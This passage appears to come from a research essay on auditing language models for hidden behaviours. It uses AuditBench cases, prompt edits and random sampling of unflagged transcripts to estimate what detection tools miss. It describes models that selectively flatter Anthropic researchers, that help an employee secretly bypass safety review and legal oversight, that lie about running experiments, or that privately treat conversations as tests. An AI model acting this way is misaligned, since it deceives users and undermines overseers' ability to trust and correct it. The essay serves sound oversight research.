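A less demanding policy is to use the tool only to suggest hypotheses, which auditors then check by other means. One AuditBench model gives Anthropic researchers only positive feedback and treats everyone else normally. An agent with chat alone rarely discovered this. A black-box tool that makes the model write the user's side of a conversation produced users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent then asked the model questions in ordinary conversation to test how it treated people from different AI companies. The answers exposed the favouritism, so nobody had to trust the tool.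 With this tool, the agent succeeded in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another. None of the white-box tools helped, but auditors would check a lead from an autoencoder in the same way.

Auditors can also check by editing the prompt. In one conversation, a model helped an employee secretly bypass a company's safety review and legal oversight. Karvonen and colleagues traced this to a line in the model's instructions telling it to be "direct, honest, and bold". These investigations are already cheap with Claude Opus, and a cheaper model can run them for less than a tenth of the cost. The result does not depend on how clever the investigator is, because it comes from sampling the audited model's answers again.

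Under this policy, a false lead wastes effort but should not produce a false conclusion. The waste can still be serious, as it was with honesty steering in AuditBench. So even a tool that only suggests hypotheses should pass negative controls, and there should be evidence that auditors find more with it than with other methods in the same amount of time.

An audit can also come to rely on the tool's failure to flag something without anyone noticing. Suppose a tool flags 300 of 10,000 transcripts, and reviewers read only those 300. They are in effect treating the other 9,700 as free of problems. The reviewers could also read 300 of the unflagged transcripts, chosen at random. If they confirm 60 problems among the flagged transcripts and find 3 in the random sample, then about 1% of the unflagged transcripts, or 97, probably contain problems too. The tool would have caught about 38% of the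 total. With only three cases in the sample, the number missed could plausibly be anywhere from 20 to 280. Even so, this rough estimate comes from the model under audit, and a test on implanted behaviours can't provide that.

The random sample works only for problems that reviewers can recognise without the tool. If a model lies about running an experiment, reviewers can tell when the transcript shows that it had no way to run one. But they would miss that a model privately treated a conversation as a test if it never wrote so and its behaviour looked normal. Steering can help, but it is also an interpretability tool and needs negative controls. A developer has to validate the tool for such questions on models like the one it is about to release, or record the answer as unknown.
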